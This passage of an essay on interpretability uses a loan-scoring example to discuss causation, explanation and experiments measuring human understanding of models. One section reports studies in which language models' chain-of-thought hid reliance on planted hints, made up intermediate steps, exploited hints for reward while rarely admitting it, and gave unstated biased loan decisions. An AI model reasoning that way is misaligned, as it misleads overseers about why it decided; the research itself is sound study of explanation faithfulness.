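| Missed payment, heavy debts, older job (3 points) | Payment | Payment; debts | Payment | Payment |
| All three facts (4 points) | None | Payment; debts; job | Payment; debts; job | Payment with debts; payment with job |

The applicant in the middle row shows why Halpern and Pearl updated their definition. Her debts would have mattered if she had a clean payment record and a new job, so the original version counts them as a cause, even though she doesn't have a new job. If one removes only the missed payment, she gets the loan despite her debts, so the updated version excludes them. The example that prompted the change has the same structure. A prisoner dies if one guard loads a gun and a colleague fires it, or if a third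 person loads and fires his own. When the guard loads the gun but only the third person fires, the original version still counts the guard's loading as a cause of the death.

For the applicant with all three facts, the original and updated versions count each fact as a cause. Under the modified version, the causes are the two pairs, and each fact alone is only part of a cause. Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call causes will often be parts of causes in his sense. A letter listing all three facts would give what Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, call a sufficient cause, which meets the first two conditions but need not be minimal.

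The facts could instead be ranked by responsibility. Miller describes a measure by Chockler and Halpern, 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before a fact becomes decisive. For the applicant with 2 points, the debts and the job each get 1. For the applicant with 4 points, all three facts get one half, even though the missed payment carries twice as many points as either of the others and belongs to both pairs.

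What counts as a cause also depends on which variables one includes. Suppose the lender replaced its points table with an equivalent decision tree that tests for missed payments first. The lender would then refuse the applicant with all three facts at the first test, without checking her debts or her job. As in the bottle example, one factor settled the outcome before the others could. If one adds variables that record where in the tree the refusal happened, the missed payment becomes a cause on its own under all three versions, and the debts and the job are no longer causes.

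Two models can make the same decision about every loan applicant, yet the cause of one applicant's refusal can differ between them. That seems to me an accurate account of what happened, but it doesn't help her much, because she would still need to fix two things to get a loan.

Halpern knows of no way to prove that a definition of causation is the right one, and asks only that it be useful.

### Which causes people want to hear

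An applicant who asks why the lender refused her doesn't want every set of facts that meets these conditions. Miller draws four findings from research on how people explain things to each other. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, pick out one or two causes, prefer causes to probabilities, and explain in conversation.

Miller illustrates the contrast with an imaginary program that sorts pictures of arthropods. Spiders have eight legs, eight eyes and no wings, while beetles have six legs, two eyes and two wings. If someone asks why the program labeled a picture a spider rather than a beetle, it's enough to point to the eight legs. If they ask why it labeled a picture a fly rather than a beetle, the number of legs doesn't explain the label, because both insects have six. In Miller's table flies have five eyes, so pointing to the eyes would answer the question.

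Miller calls the outcome that didn't happen the foil. In the loan example, the applicant with heavy debts and a new job might ask why the lender refused her but accepted a colleague with equally heavy debts and ten years in the job. The answer is her new job. If she instead asks about another recent recruit who got a loan, the answer is her debts. Both facts are but-for causes of her refusal, but each question makes only one of them relevant. *Mathematical Explanations* (2024) includes the contrast in a version of Halpern's definition of cause, in which one value rather than another causes one outcome rather than another.

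People who ask why something happened often don't state the foil, the alternative they have in mind. "Because she was hot" explains why Elizabeth opened the door rather than leaving it closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning. A lender that writes to thousands of applicants has to guess each one's foil. Miller suggests using the normal case as the default foil, which here might be a typical applicant who got the loan.

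Even with a foil, there can be too many causes to list. Miller cites a story about a fatal car accident that has more than 20 events and 30 causes in only a few paragraphs. When Kahneman and Tversky asked readers to complete a sentence beginning "if only", they tended to imagine a different route if they had read that the victim took an unusual way home, and a different departure time if they had read that he left work early. Similarly, people explain the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger by its faulty seals, not by the oxygen in the atmosphere, which is there at every launch. The lender's cutoff is likewise a cause of every refusal, so hardly anyone would mention it unless the lender had just changed it.

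Selecting causes makes explanations manageable but can also mislead. In experiments by the psychologist Lombrozo, people tended to explain a patient's symptoms by one disease even when the figures they were given made a combination of diseases more likely. An applicant with all three facts against her could make the same mistake by blaming only the missed payment and expecting a loan once it no longer counts.

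Probabilities are a poor substitute for causes in an explanation. Miller imagines a student who asks why she got 50% on an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50% won't satisfy her. Knowing why most of them did would help, and knowing what went wrong in her own answers would help more.

Finally, an explanation is usually part of a conversation, and each answer can raise a question about a different kind of cause. After hearing about the spider's eight legs, Miller's imaginary user asks how the program knew there were eight, and it highlights the legs it counted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it refers to its training examples. When the user objects that an octopus also has eight legs, it replies that its job is only to classify arthropods. Its answers refer first to the features of the picture, then to the training data, and then to the program's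 purpose.

For these reasons, Miller argues that extracting a chain of causes and showing it to someone is not enough to explain a decision. Somebody must also select the causes that answer the question and convey them to a person who may know little about the system. Listing all the weights in the mammogram network, for example, would accomplish neither step.

### The cause in the model and the cause in the world

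Correlated features make it easy to confuse the reason the lender's model refuses people with the reason borrowers fail to repay.

Suppose 500 of the lender's 1,000 past borrowers had new jobs, and 400 of them had little in savings, compared with 100 of the 500 with older jobs. Suppose also that 40% of people with little in savings failed to repay, compared with 10% of everyone else, regardless of how new their jobs were. Then 170 of the borrowers with new jobs (34%) failed to repay, compared with 80 of the others (16%). If the lender never recorded savings, a model trained on its records could predict repayment better by giving a point for a new job, even though the job itself makes no difference to repayment.

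The new job is a cause of the model's refusals. But an applicant who hears this may conclude that changing jobs makes people default, and a loan officer may start advising customers to stay in their jobs. This advice could get customers a loan without making them more likely to repay it.

People can also wrongly assume that a model uses a factor because they know the factor matters. If the lender recorded both savings and time in the job, and the two nearly always went together, a model trained on those records could rely on either with almost the same loss. A loan officer who knows that savings matter would assume that the model uses them. To check, she would have to change the savings entry in an applicant's record, leave time in the job the same, and see whether the decision changed.

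Changing one fact in an applicant's record is also easier than changing it in her life. The applicant with 2 points would get the loan if her recorded debts were lower. But if she pays off one debt by skipping a payment on another, she will score 2 for the missed payment and the lender will refuse her again. The but-for test on the model holds her other facts fixed, which she may not be able to do when she pays off a debt.

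### Whether a language model's reasons are causes

Large language models add another complication because they can write out reasons for their own decisions. Many now produce a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer, and developers train reasoning models to do this at length. This text may only be a justification that would support the decision however the model had reached it, even though it looks like an account of the cause.

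Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, say that for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation, the answer has to depend on its steps and the text has to include every critical cause. They also want the reasoning to be sound, though less strictly, since a model may really have reasoned badly. The text needn't report every calculation as long as it is a causal abstraction, a simplified but correct account of the computation. They used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and estimated that about 22% rely on the text as a true account of how the model works.

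Barez and colleagues describe two cases in which researchers compared what a model wrote with its internal workings. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku combined a rough estimate, similar to looking up a sum in a memorized table, with a calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, the method taught in school. In the other case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that arrived at 4, but it had worked backwards from the hint and made up an intermediate value to fit.

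Researchers can rarely inspect a model this closely, so most experiments apply the but-for test only to inputs and outputs. The best known is reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic. According to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, they added six kinds of hints to multiple-choice questions and examined cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Models that learned through further training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

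Young ran a similar test on 12 models whose weights are public. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of six hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a written hint switched the answer to the one it suggested. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 70% of these cases, ranging from 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The number of parameters a model used had little to do with its rate.

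These rates depend heavily on who judges. Young also used a more lenient method, which accepted any reasoning with certain keywords and sent the rest to a panel of three other models:

| What the hint was | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
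| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's opinion shows the problem best. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Sonnet classified only about half of it as presenting the opinion as a reason for the answer. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 75%, almost double Anthropic's, and he attributes the gap to more explicit hints, a broader standard of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model. The rise from 25% or 39% to 70% therefore doesn't show progress between 2025 and 2026. However, there is some evidence that training to reason helps. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than other models.

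An applicant would probably see only the final answer, which leaves out the cause more often than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer. In 55% of them, the reasoning mentioned the hint but the final answer left it out. In another 12%, neither mentioned it.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since a text can leave out one cause and still describe others correctly. How much the omission matters depends on the foil. If the question is why the model chose B rather than the answer it gives without a hint, a text that omits the hint doesn't answer it, because the hint is the only difference between the two cases. If the question is why the model chose B rather than some other option, the reasons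 in the text may be genuine.

Researchers also disagree about whether a model's written reasoning has any effect on its answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports an experiment that stopped models after the first step of their reasoning. The models already had the right answer in fewer than 5% of the trials that would have ended correctly, which suggests that they were working it out as they wrote. But *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that the eventual answer could be detected in a model's internal activity before it had written any reasoning, though most of the models tested had no special training to reason. Both findings could easily be true, because a model may need the written steps for a hard problem but settle on the answer to an easy one before it starts writing.

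### Causes that nobody planted

Planted hints are artificial, and in real use many things might influence a model. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for such influences in three kinds of decisions, including loans. They had seven language models act as loan officers and judge 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another model suggested factors that might matter and rewrote the applications in pairs that differed, as far as possible, only in one factor. The researchers reported a factor if it shifted decisions by a statistically significant amount and the loan officer models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

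Five of the seven models favored women by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, usually without citing gender. Some also favored applicants who wrote formally or had better English. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often, but its reasoning cited religion in only 12% of the flipped decisions. In one pair, the applications differed only in a sentence about religious affiliation. The model rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income, and approved the other on the grounds that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation would look reasonable on its own, but the debts can't explain the different decisions because they were the same in both applications.

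These effects are small, so in most cases religion or gender did not change the decision. The test also depends on edits that change only one thing. A quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors, but some edits that passed may still have changed more. For example, Arcuschin and colleagues warn that names associated with women may be correlated with particular occupations in the data, which could affect the direction of an apparent bias. To check the method, they instructed a model to apply known biases. The method detected 85% of the biases the model was told to hide and wrongly flagged none of those it stated openly.

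Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, began with odd behavior and searched for its cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code that picks a random number. For inputs of 10 and 2, it gave the function's range as 2 to 9, when the correct range is 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts when the inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b". The original names were misleading the model, and the wrong answer alone could not have revealed this.

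The team then gave another model three tools for reading a language model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits would change the behavior. None of the tools improved its predictions. Both the feature and the behavior usually appeared in the tools' output, but their appearing together doesn't show that one caused the other. In one analysis, the output included a statement that the feature caused the behavior for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered.

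Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic about models' explanations. They object that planted hints work only on models that fall for them, which newer models do less often. Instead, they tested whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's next decision. They took 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two respects. Five other models, acting as predictors, saw the answer to one case and guessed the answer to the other, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes:

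(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for instance, the score is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. The 18 models scored between 11% and 37%. But for each model, between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, again killing the men.

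Better prediction doesn't prove that an explanation gives the cause, as the clerk who predicts loan decisions from addresses shows. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. The scores fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points (from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family). The difference may well be evidence, as they argue, that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. But around nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from a model that had no part in the decision. Most of the benefit therefore came from a good account of why someone might give that answer, which is closer to a justification than to a cause.

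## Measuring how well people understand

Mayne and colleagues scored explanations by how much they helped other language models predict a decision. Most researchers who study understanding test people instead. They show volunteers a model or an explanation of it, give them a task and count the correct answers. This turns the "degree" in Miller's definition into a number, but one that depends on who takes part, what they have to do and which cases the researchers choose.

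### Three levels of testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability into three levels, from realistic and expensive to artificial and cheap. The lender could run all of them:

| Level | Who takes part | What the lender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Loan officers | Have them review real applications with the points table, and count the wrong refusals they catch |
| Human-grounded | Lay volunteers | Have them predict the decision for invented applicants |
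| Functionally grounded | Nobody | Count the questions in the table |

In an application-grounded test, the people who will use a model do their real job with it, or part of the job if the whole would take too long. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want researchers to check how much an explanation written by a person would help. These tests give the best evidence that a model is useful, but Miller defined interpretability as how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, which is not quite the same as usefulness. A loan officer might catch more wrong refusals only because reading the table slows her down, without learning anything about what caused them.

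Human-grounded tests replace the real task with a simpler one that keeps its essential difficulty. Lay volunteers are easier to find than doctors and cost less, so samples can be larger. Researchers can also control the conditions. For instance, they can test which explanations people follow under severe time pressure by using timed abstract puzzles, without running the study in an emergency room.

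A functionally grounded test needs only a computer, which calculates a proxy such as the number of rules or the depth of a tree. Doshi-Velez and Kim think such tests are suitable when a method is still immature, when experiments on people would be unethical, and above all when human experiments have already validated the proxy. The lender can easily count the questions in its table, but it can't tell from the count how well applicants will understand the table until somebody has tried tables of different lengths on them. One problem Doshi-Velez and Kim left open is which proxies work for which real tasks.

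### Tasks and measures

Most experiments on understanding are human-grounded, and they reuse a handful of tasks. With the points table, the tasks could look like this:

- Forward simulation: volunteers see an applicant's record and predict the decision. This is roughly a test of Lipton's simulatability.
- Counterfactual simulation: volunteers see a record and a refusal, and work out what would have to change for the applicant to get the loan. In an easier version, the researchers name a change and ask whether it would make a difference.
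- Verification: volunteers see a record and a proposed decision, and check whether the decision follows from the table.
- Error detection: volunteers judge whether the lender has made a mistake.
- Forced choice: volunteers read two explanations and pick the better one.

In a forced-choice test, people pick the explanation they prefer, but they may not understand it any better than the other one. In other tests, researchers usually record how accurate people are, how long they take, and how confident or satisfied they feel.

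Accuracy should be compared with a baseline. The lender refuses five of the eight kinds of applicant, so if each kind comes up equally often, a volunteer who has never seen the table can score 62.5% by answering "refuse" every time. A score of 70% on forward simulation would therefore be poor.

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, prefer counterfactual questions to simulation as a test of understanding. They call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how changing a feature will change the output, and can reliably adjust that response. Their example model adds up the weights of thousands of words to judge whether a text is positive or negative. Nobody could do the whole sum in their head, but anyone can look up the weight of a single word and see what deleting it would do. A person who can simulate a model can also predict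 the effect of a change, by simulating the model with and without it, but a person who can predict that effect can't necessarily simulate the whole model.

This works better for scores than for yes-or-no decisions. Someone who knows that heavy debts add 1 point can predict how paying them off would change any applicant's score. But paying them off would change the decision only for applicants with a new job and no missed payment, and predicting that requires knowing the rest of the rule.

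Counterfactual tasks are also closer to Miller's definition, because a change that reverses a decision identifies a but-for cause. But they share the weakness of the but-for test. No single change would get a loan for the applicant with all three facts against her. A volunteer who understands the table will answer "no difference" for each fact, and so will one who thinks the lender refuses everybody. Researchers can tell the two apart only by asking about two changes at once.

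### Comprehension as a test score

Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, defined comprehensibility as a test score. They took the idea from school reading tests, in which a child reads a passage and then answers questions about it. The comprehensibility of a program P for a population S, written C(S, P), is the mean accuracy with which people from S can use P to classify new, randomly drawn cases "after brief study" of the program and without looking at it again.

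Suppose 100 applicants study the points table for a minute, hand it back, and then each judge ten new cases. If they get 870 of the 1,000 answers right, the table's comprehensibility for applicants is 0.87. The same table would have a different value for accountants, so the definition addresses the complaint that interpretability depends on the audience.

It does not mention causes, and it deals with them less well. Because the cases are chosen at random, rare ones hardly affect the score. If only 2% of applicants have heavy debts, a new job and a clean payment record, someone who believes the lender looks only at missed payments will score 98%.

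In 1988, the computer scientist Donald Michie set out three standards for machine learning. A weak learner only gets better at prediction as it sees more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols. An ultra-strong learner also teaches it to people, who then do better than they would have by studying the data themselves. Muggleton and colleagues wanted a way to test systems against this last standard, which nobody had documented trying before.

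Researchers invented a chemistry problem whose hidden rule had the same structure as "grandparent of". They gave it to 43 cognitive science students who knew the programming language Prolog. Of the 22 students who first had to find the rule from examples, 13 tried to write it down and one succeeded. Excluding that student, the group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a comprehension test. The students then saw the rules that a system called Metagol had learned from the same examples, and their average on a second test rose to 5.24.

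Some of that gain could have come from practice, since these students took the test twice. The other 21 students took it only once, after doing an unrelated task and then seeing Metagol's rules, and averaged 4.33. That was not significantly different from 5.24 (p = 0.119), and both averages are far above 1.76.

People can be taught to understand a rule that they cannot find for themselves. But the experiment tested only one rule, on students who could already read Prolog. It also compared Metagol's rules only with no help at all. A brief hint from a teacher that the rule works like "grandparent" might have helped just as much.

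### Explanations that do harm

Once comprehension is a score, researchers can subtract one score from another. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, defined the effect of an explanation as

E = (accuracy of people who study the explanation) − (accuracy of people who study only the examples)

An explanation is beneficial if E is above zero and harmful if it is below.

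They tested this with tic-tac-toe. In three trials with the ordinary game, explanations had no consistent effect. The researchers thought this was because adults already played well and schoolchildren had too much to take in. So they disguised tic-tac-toe as the Island Game, in which players occupy nine territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three pieces of the same resource. A system called MIPlain learned rules for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The rule for winning in two is to make a move that gives the player two "pairs" and leaves the opponent none, where a pair is a line with two of one player's marks and an empty third place.

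Participants recruited online answered 15 questions, trained on further positions, and answered 15 more. During training everyone learned which moves were right, but only one group saw explanations, in words and pictures, based on MIPlain's rules. The main analysis compared 29 people in each group:

| Position | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| Win in one move | No observable effect |
| Win in two moves | Better than learning alone (p = 0.028) |
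| Win in three moves | Performance fell after the explanations (p = 0.005) |

Ai and colleagues explain this pattern with what they call a cognitive window. A rule helps only if it is short enough for people to learn and takes less mental effort to apply than solving the problem from scratch. People can see a winning move without a rule, so an explanation saves them no effort. The rule for winning in three moves is so long that people learn only part of it, which can leave them worse off than having no rule.

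This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers estimated the longest rule people could handle from the written answers of participants in the same experiments, so the results are consistent with the window but don't test it independently. They also excluded participants who started very well or very badly, which reduced the sample from 90 people to 58. In a second sample, of university students, they could analyze only nine people, two of whom had learned without explanations.

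Even so, the result for three moves matters for Miller's definition, because those explanations gave the true reasons why a move was correct. A lender that sends applicants a complete and accurate account of a complicated model could likewise leave them knowing less than a few examples would.

### Which kinds of complexity matter

A shorter program can be harder to understand than a longer one, so length is an imperfect proxy for difficulty. In another experiment, Muggleton and colleagues gave 78 students short Prolog programs that defined four family relationships, without telling them which. Written out in full, "great-grandparent" takes eight lines and "ancestor" only four. But the definition of "ancestor" refers to itself, because an ancestor is a parent or the parent of an ancestor. The students averaged about 6.2 out of 7 on "great-grandparent" and 4.2 on "ancestor".

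Two details of the design weaken this comparison. Everyone did "ancestor" last, so some students may have been tired. Half of them also saw each program in a version with a helper concept, equivalent to "parent", which cut "great-grandparent" to three lines. The helper seemed to raise scores only for "great-grandparent", and only when the names were meaningless and the students had to answer the questions before thinking of a name for the program. Even then, the improvement was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

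The experiment also tested whether time could replace accuracy as a measure of understanding. Students who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.38, so time accounted for only about 14% of the variance in scores.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, studied which kinds of complexity people find hardest. They used decision sets, which are collections of if-then rules, and wrote the rules by hand to resemble ones a machine might learn. The rules recommended either food or medicine to aliens. Participants had no prior knowledge of what aliens need or like, so they had to rely on the rules. Each question was about a different alien so that participants couldn't carry over what they had learned.

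Across six experiments, Lage and colleagues varied the size of the rule set (the number of rules and the length of each recommendation), the number of new concepts, and how often the same condition appeared in different rules. The rules either named the new concepts or spelled them out each time. Participants predicted recommendations, verified them, and judged whether a change to the alien's situation would make a recommendation wrong. New concepts affected performance more than repeated conditions did, and the trends were consistent across the tasks and for both food and medicine.

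A lender could shorten the loan rule by defining an applicant as "overstretched" if she has heavy debts and a new job, then refusing anyone who is overstretched or has missed a payment. This version makes the same decisions as the points table and fits on one line, but the applicant has to learn a new word first. A proxy that counts only lines would give the rule a better score for using that word.

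Lage and colleagues kept out participants' prior beliefs by using aliens, which was sensible for comparing rules. But real applicants and loan officers have such beliefs, and an experiment about aliens can't measure how often they read those beliefs into a rule.

Huysmans and colleagues (2011) compared several model formats on credit scoring, in a study summarized by Muggleton and colleagues. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables, which list the outcome for each combination of conditions, than with the other formats. In a 2016 study by Lakkaraju and colleagues, people who saw decision sets described the classes three times as accurately as people who saw decision lists, in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Both results concern particular models on particular tasks, and a badly written table could surely be harder to understand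 than a good decision tree.

### Visible models and missed mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2018) tested the common assumption that users who can see inside a model are better at catching its mistakes. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 lay people estimated what apartments in New York had sold for, with the help of a model's predictions.

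The model was a linear formula that used two features for some participants, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and eight for others. Some participants saw the formula with its weights, while others saw only which features it used and the price it predicted. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. The researchers built the two formulas so that their rounded predictions matched for nearly all the apartments in the test, so any difference in behavior had to come from how they presented the model.

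In the first experiment, people who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. The best group's average error was $129,000 lower than the worst group's, for apartments that sold for about $1.2 million on average. In a later analysis of the same data, people who saw the eight-feature formula guessed less accurately than the other three groups taken together. Showing people more of a model therefore did not reliably help them guess its predictions.

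Participants who saw the two-feature formula were better at simulating the model, but they followed its predictions no more closely than participants who had the hidden eight-feature model. For ordinary apartments, participants with any version of the model were more accurate than those without one, but they would have been even more accurate if they had copied its predictions.

The researchers had also included apartments that the model was bound to overprice. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms squeezed into 726 square feet. Each bathroom added $350,000 to the prediction, so the model valued it at $1.5 million. People who saw the two-feature formula put it at $1.48 million on average, hardly correcting the model at all, and people who couldn't see inside the model corrected it more. The later experiments tried to find out why:

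| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct this apartment's price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical US levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they met the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

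Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons. In the first two experiments, people guessed what the model would predict just before giving their own estimates. Those who could see the formula guessed high, and may have kept their own estimates close to that guess. The formula may also have distracted people from the unusual number of bathrooms. The difference remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing, and this favors the second reason, but a one-line warning removed the difference.

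Researchers caught the asthma effect in the pneumonia model because they could read the model, which seems to conflict with these findings. But they were experts who examined the model itself and knew that asthma is dangerous. The participants in the apartment experiments were lay people pricing one apartment after another, and nobody had asked them to look for flaws in the formula.

The visible two-feature formula was therefore the most interpretable version on one measure and among the least interpretable on another. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure interpretability directly and can only infer it from what people do. They regard it as a human property that designers can influence, for example by removing features.

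Under Miller's definition, the results for forward simulation and error detection conflict less, because detecting an error requires more than knowing the cause of a decision. A participant could understand that three bathrooms had pushed the price up and still not realize that buyers wouldn't pay for them. Forward simulation is the fairer test of whether she understands the model, but a lender who wants to stop bad decisions should care more about error detection. The experiments covered only lay people, one kind of formula and one kind of decision, so loan officers using a decision tree might behave differently.

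### Language models in place of people

Experiments with people are slow, while language models can answer the same questions in seconds. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) had people and language models rate or use the same kind of explanation, and the two groups disagreed.

The researchers wanted to teach people how to find a fault in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test splits the possible faults into two equally likely groups. If there are eight equally likely faults, a test that splits them four and four yields 1 bit of information, whereas a test that singles out one of them yields only 0.54. The researchers scored each choice by the information it would yield, rescaled so that the best available test scored 1.

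A learning system first worked out the strategy as a program. Two language models trained on code then put the program into plain English, and a third model summarized their versions as an explanation. Three models, DeepSeek R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, rated the explanations for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth. They rated these explanations higher than ones a single model had written without help. On two other tasks, they also rated them higher than explanations from hand-written templates, even though the templates had successfully taught people in earlier experiments.

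The researchers then tried the explanations on 144 people. Sixty-two studied explanations that the models had written, 42 studied short ones by experts, and 40 learned from the training problems alone. Afterwards everyone chose tests for circuits, for blocked water pipes and for finding a number in an ordered list. The same strategy works well on all three tasks. The groups did not differ significantly on any of them (p = 0.32, 0.85 and 0.41).

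With groups of this size, the experiment could have missed a small benefit. Among the 56 people who did best on their first question, those given the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than both other groups. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and its groups averaged fewer than 20 people. The researchers suspect that the models' explanations were too long for the task. The judges had no instruction to penalize length unless the language became too technical.

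When the researchers checked the top-rated explanations for one of the three lessons, they found that some ignored the structure of the circuit, a critical error, so they had to choose one that was correct. A lender that relied on such ratings could send applicants a fluent letter that gave the wrong reasons for its decision.

Using a model as the judge departs from Miller's definition in two ways. The model is not a person, and it only rates the explanation, whereas a volunteer has to use it. Mayne and colleagues avoided the second problem by having their models predict decisions, but their score still measures how well one model can use another's explanation, not how well a person can. People get bored or lose their place in a rule with hundreds of conditions, and a model does not, so it may well do best with the explanations that overwhelm people.

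Doshi-Velez and Kim call a model that stands in for a volunteer a proxy, and researchers have to validate it on people first. Ai and colleagues tried this for one task, and the models' ratings did not predict what people learned. Those models are now well behind the best ones. Newer models might predict human learning better, especially if researchers told them about people's limits, but their ratings would still need checking against people. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends the same check for scientific discoveries made by machines, by testing whether people can correctly use what a machine has learned.

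### Right answers and felt understanding

A person can score high on any of these tasks and still be wrong about the cause, like the clerk who predicts refusals from addresses. Milder versions of this occurred in the experiments. After the Island Game, Ai and colleagues asked some participants to explain their moves in writing. For positions that took three moves to win, none of the 86 answers met the standard for a good explanation, although about 57% of the moves were right.

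These players' answers were graded against MIPlain's rules, so a player who gave a different but sensible reason would have scored badly. Some players may also have understood more than they could put into words. Similarly, 46 of the 78 students who read Prolog programs gave the "grandfather" program a wrong name but still averaged 5.15 out of 7 on questions about it, compared with 6.68 for those who named it correctly. People seem able to apply a rule fairly well before they recognize what it describes.

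Forward simulation can also underestimate a person's understanding. A loan applicant may know why the lender refused her but fail the test because she can't predict its decision about a neighbor.

People also can't be relied on to notice how much they understand. In the first apartment experiment, participants who saw the two-feature formula rated their confidence in the model a quarter of a point higher, on a five-point scale, than those given the eight-feature version with its formula hidden, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. The difference in confidence was small and did not reappear in the second experiment, so it is weak evidence.

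Other fields offer similar evidence. Weld and Bansal cite the psychologist Koehler, who found that people thought a claim more likely to be true simply because they were given an explanation for it. Lage and colleagues describe a 2015 study of medical decision aids by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased users' trust but also made them rely on the system too much. With short explanations or none, users relied on the system less but also trusted it less. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues found that even data scientists put too much trust in two popular interpretability tools and misused them. A lender that asked applicants whether its letters were clear would mostly learn how the letters made them feel.

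One remedy is to ask people for their reasons as well as their answers. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defense research agency DARPA, see promise in having people predict a system's output and then interviewing them. An interviewer would quickly find out about the clerk's addresses. They also point out that experiments tacitly require participants to explain the system to themselves. A volunteer who has to predict 20 decisions may work out a rule that an ordinary applicant, who reads only one letter, never would. Her score would then overstate how well applicants understand their refusals.

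Another remedy is to choose test cases that would reveal particular mistakes. To catch the clerk's mistake, a researcher could show him two applicants with identical records and different addresses. To catch someone who thinks that only missed payments count, she needs an applicant with heavy debts and a new job but no missed payments. If three yes-or-no facts describe each applicant, she can ask about all eight possible kinds. With 40 facts there are about 1.1 trillion kinds, so she has to guess in advance which wrong theories people are likely to hold.

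## Formal definitions that have been proposed

Choosing test cases requires some idea of what a person who understands the model would get right, and several researchers have tried to write that idea as a formula. Most of these formulas make only part of Miller's definition exact. They tend to include either the person or the cause of the decision, but not both.

### Agreement between two systems

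Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, treat a model and a person alike, as systems that turn inputs into outputs. System B, the model, is δ-interpretable by system A, the person, on a case x if

dist(f_A(x), f_B(x)) < δ

Here f_A(x) is the person's answer for x, f_B(x) is the model's answer, "dist" is the distance between the two, and δ is a tolerance. If the condition holds for a share u of all the cases the model can handle, the model is u-δ interpretable by that person.

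The loan rule gives only two answers, so the distance can be 0 when the person and the lender agree and 1 when they don't. If someone thinks the lender refuses only people who have missed a payment, their answers match the lender's for seven of the eight kinds of applicant, so u is 0.875. The tolerance matters when a model outputs a number. If the model puts an applicant's risk of default at 20% and a loan officer puts it at 22%, they agree with a tolerance of 5 percentage points but not with a tolerance of 1. A stricter tolerance therefore lowers u, which makes u hard to interpret without knowing the tolerance.

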